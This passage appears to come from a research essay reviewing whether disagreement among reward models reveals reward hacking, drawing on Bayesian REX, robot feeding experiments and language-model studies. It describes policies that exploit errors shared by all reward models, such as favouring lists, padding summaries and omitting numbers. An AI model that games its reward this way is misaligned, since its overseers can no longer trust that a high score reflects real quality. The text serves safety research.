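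Tien and colleagues did not measure disagreement between reward models, but the feeding error is easy to reproduce in a posterior over linear weights. Let the reward be w × d, where d is the spoon's position: −0.3 in front of the patient, 0 at the mouth and +0.3 behind the head. In all the recordings the spoon is in front of the face, where a larger d is better, so the posterior for w might have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A spoon at the mouth then scores 0, while a spoon behind the head scores 3 on average, with a 5% quantile of about 2.8. Every plausible reward wrongly favors the spoon behind the head, because a reward with a single weight on d cannot peak at the mouth.

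Hiding information from the reward model had the largest effect. When the reward model could not observe what happened to the food, the resulting policy succeeded in 4% of feeding attempts, compared with 97% when it could. The robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food either, so the missing information made the learned reward worse but did not prevent the robot from doing the task.

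Errors in the preference labels also made the policies worse, and accuracy on held-out pairs did little to reveal this. One comparison measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward, where 0 means they are equivalent. On the training recordings, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies reached in training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Holding out a few ranked games is still worthwhile for Bayesian REX, but it tests the reward only on games like the demonstrations.

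### Early tests on language reward models

Most of the evidence on whether shared errors dominate in practice comes from language models. Gleave and Irving made one of the first direct tests in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built each reward model from a copy of the same pretrained language model, added a new random final layer, and trained it on a random half of the comparisons between text summaries.

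To know the right answers exactly, the researchers had a separate reward model generate the labels. They then checked whether the networks disagreed more on comparisons where their combined prediction was further off. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three networks and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 human comparisons to train on, but accuracy was no better than with random choices. They suspected that the networks were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

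Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the true standard and trained small ones to imitate its preferences. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong and they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the small models' average score, quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. It did not fall when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, so disagreement evidently carried information that the average lacked. Random label errors are a favourable case for ensembles, though, because they don't consistently reward any particular bad habit.

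A year later, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a structure closer to that of Bayesian REX, with three linear scoring layers on one shared network. This reduced the fall in quality compared with a single reward model. The experiment treated the scores of a larger model from the same family as the true reward, so it could not detect errors common to the whole family.

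Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked directly for shared errors using human preference data. For each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and model size. Yet two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. During policy training on a summarising task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs also diverged, most of all when training allowed the policy to move far from its starting point.

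Disagreement therefore generally rises as a policy's outputs become less like the reward models' training data. But Eisenstein and colleagues found five flaws that it did not expose, because every reward model scored them highly. About 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the trained assistant's outputs. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

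Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Bayesian REX has an advantage here because the spread of its sampled rewards grows with distance from the ranked games, as long as the encoder's features capture the difference.

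### Evidence from 2026

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report encouraging results with a method that needs only one reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average. The method calculates how much the weights w of the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse that decision:

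$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

For answer j, A_j is its score minus the group average, h_j is its feature vector, and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. An answer that scores 0.5 above average and lies 2 units from the group's centre has a Δ of 0.5/2 = 0.25. If it lay 10 units away, Δ would be 0.5/10 = 0.05, and the decision to reinforce it would be much less secure. Training gives less weight to answers with a small Δ.

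On summarising and instruction-following tasks, this method beat several alternatives, including a penalty on ensemble disagreement, in most settings, as judged by a larger reward model. The method works only by trusting some scores less than others, so its success suggests that Δ contains information about which scores are wrong.

But Δ depends on the same frozen features as the score, so it misses the same kind of mistake as Bayesian REX. An answer that scores 3 points above average just because it is a list, and lies 2 units from the centre, has a Δ of 1.5. The method would treat its score as one of the most reliable in the group.

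Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in tests on simple grid worlds and simulated walking robots. The method discounts rewards where an ensemble's value estimates differ or where annotators disagree. Singha states the key assumption openly, which is that greater uncertainty allows greater reward error and that little uncertainty guarantees a small one:

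$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat R - R^*|\big]\le f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$$

Here σ_m is the disagreement among value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and f increases with both. A shared error breaks this assumption because it can be large when both disagreements are close to zero. The annotators were also simulated, so where they disagreed depended on how Singha built them.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) directly compare disagreement with the damage from reward hacking. They trained a language model on preferences at three levels of caution, with higher levels meant to keep it closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems.

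| Level of caution | Cumulative hacking damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| Middle | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| High | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Disagreement rose with damage, as a useful warning signal should, but three settings would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Between the middle and high settings, damage more than tripled while disagreement rose by only 3%, so a cut-off on disagreement would hardly have separated them. The paper describes the link between disagreement and damage within each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

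The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It adds up the periods when the reward models' score, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true accuracy. The paper says the gap between the two was mostly negative and concludes that the reward models overestimated performance, but under the paper's definition, a negative gap means they underestimated it.

The theoretical work of 2026 is less favourable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging many reward models reduces reward hacking if their errors share no common bias. If they do share a bias, adding more models leads to the policy that is best under the biased average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that penalising uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty estimate tracks real gaps in what the model has learned. It adds that standard preference training makes this harder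 because it records 51% and 99% preferences as the same label.

Disagreement among language reward models seems to be a weak but real signal of error. It works best on errors that vary from one model to another, but the exploits Eisenstein and colleagues documented are mostly errors that the models share.

### Reducing the shared error

Defenders of uncertainty-based checks can reply that shared error is reducible. Evaluators with less in common should share fewer mistakes, outside checks can reveal the mistakes that remain, and more varied data can correct them. Each of these claims has some support.

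Eisenstein and colleagues give the best evidence for using reward models that already differ before fine-tuning. On the summarising task, they used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with one from the original policy.

| Evaluators | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
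| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

A separate language model that had not seen the preference data also favoured the ensembles with different pretraining on this task. The difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant on the assistant task and was small on factual accuracy. The five bad habits described earlier all persisted in ensembles with different pretraining. Using different model families may not help much more, since Afrin and Shihab's four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Their audit doesn't show whether mixing families helped, because it had no same-family group of equal size.

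For Bayesian REX, the equivalent step would be to train several encoders with different tasks and random seeds, put their returns on a common scale, and pool the sampled rewards. The 2019 and 2020 versions gave opposite results for Breakout's no-op policy, so comparing them would at least have shown that the answer depended on the model. But two encoders trained on the same twelve games could still both learn to reward survival. The five separately trained T-REX networks flagged the no-op policy in Seaquest, but they also flagged nearly every good policy.

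An outside check avoids the identification problem by measuring quality directly. It works well when the measurement is exact, as in the mathematics audit, but another learned evaluator is much less reliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of the ensembles. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

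Noise in a single outside measure inflates the estimate of shared error, but using two measures with independent errors can correct this. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, adding noise of variance 1 to a single measure raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two such measures brought it back to 0.623. On the real mathematics data, however, 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

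Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they checked with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, than when they checked with the separate language model. A check trained on the same data as the evaluators can therefore share their errors.

Another approach is to look for the features responsible for a high score. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's answers before and after training, infers a reward that would explain the change, and breaks that reward down into readable features. It then identifies features that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking. When used to detect hacking, these features had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the reward model's score. This method can catch a hack that every evaluator scores highly, but it needs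 examples of that type of hack in advance. The paper also doesn't compare it with disagreement.

More varied data can correct a shared mistake, as the single no-op ranking did in Seaquest. Tien and colleagues had more discouraging results when they increased the number of labelled pairs from 780 to 52,326. The success rate rose from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. The extra recordings came from the same mix of expert and random actions, so they added quantity more than variety.

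Tien and colleagues also collected new data from the policy itself. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, labelled every new pair using the true reward, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The reward model remained accurate on test pairs, but the policies still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration, and other researchers, including Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, have had more success with similar loops. Still, the experiment shows that ranking a policy's behaviour does not always fix the reward.

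Changing the features was more effective in the itch-scratching task. Success improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had performed a scratching motion, even though this could be computed from the network's existing inputs. In Bayesian REX, new rankings change only the weights, so they can't add a missing feature. If the sampled rewards still misrank some pairs after a new ranking is added, the researcher needs to retrain the encoder on data that includes the new games and sample again.
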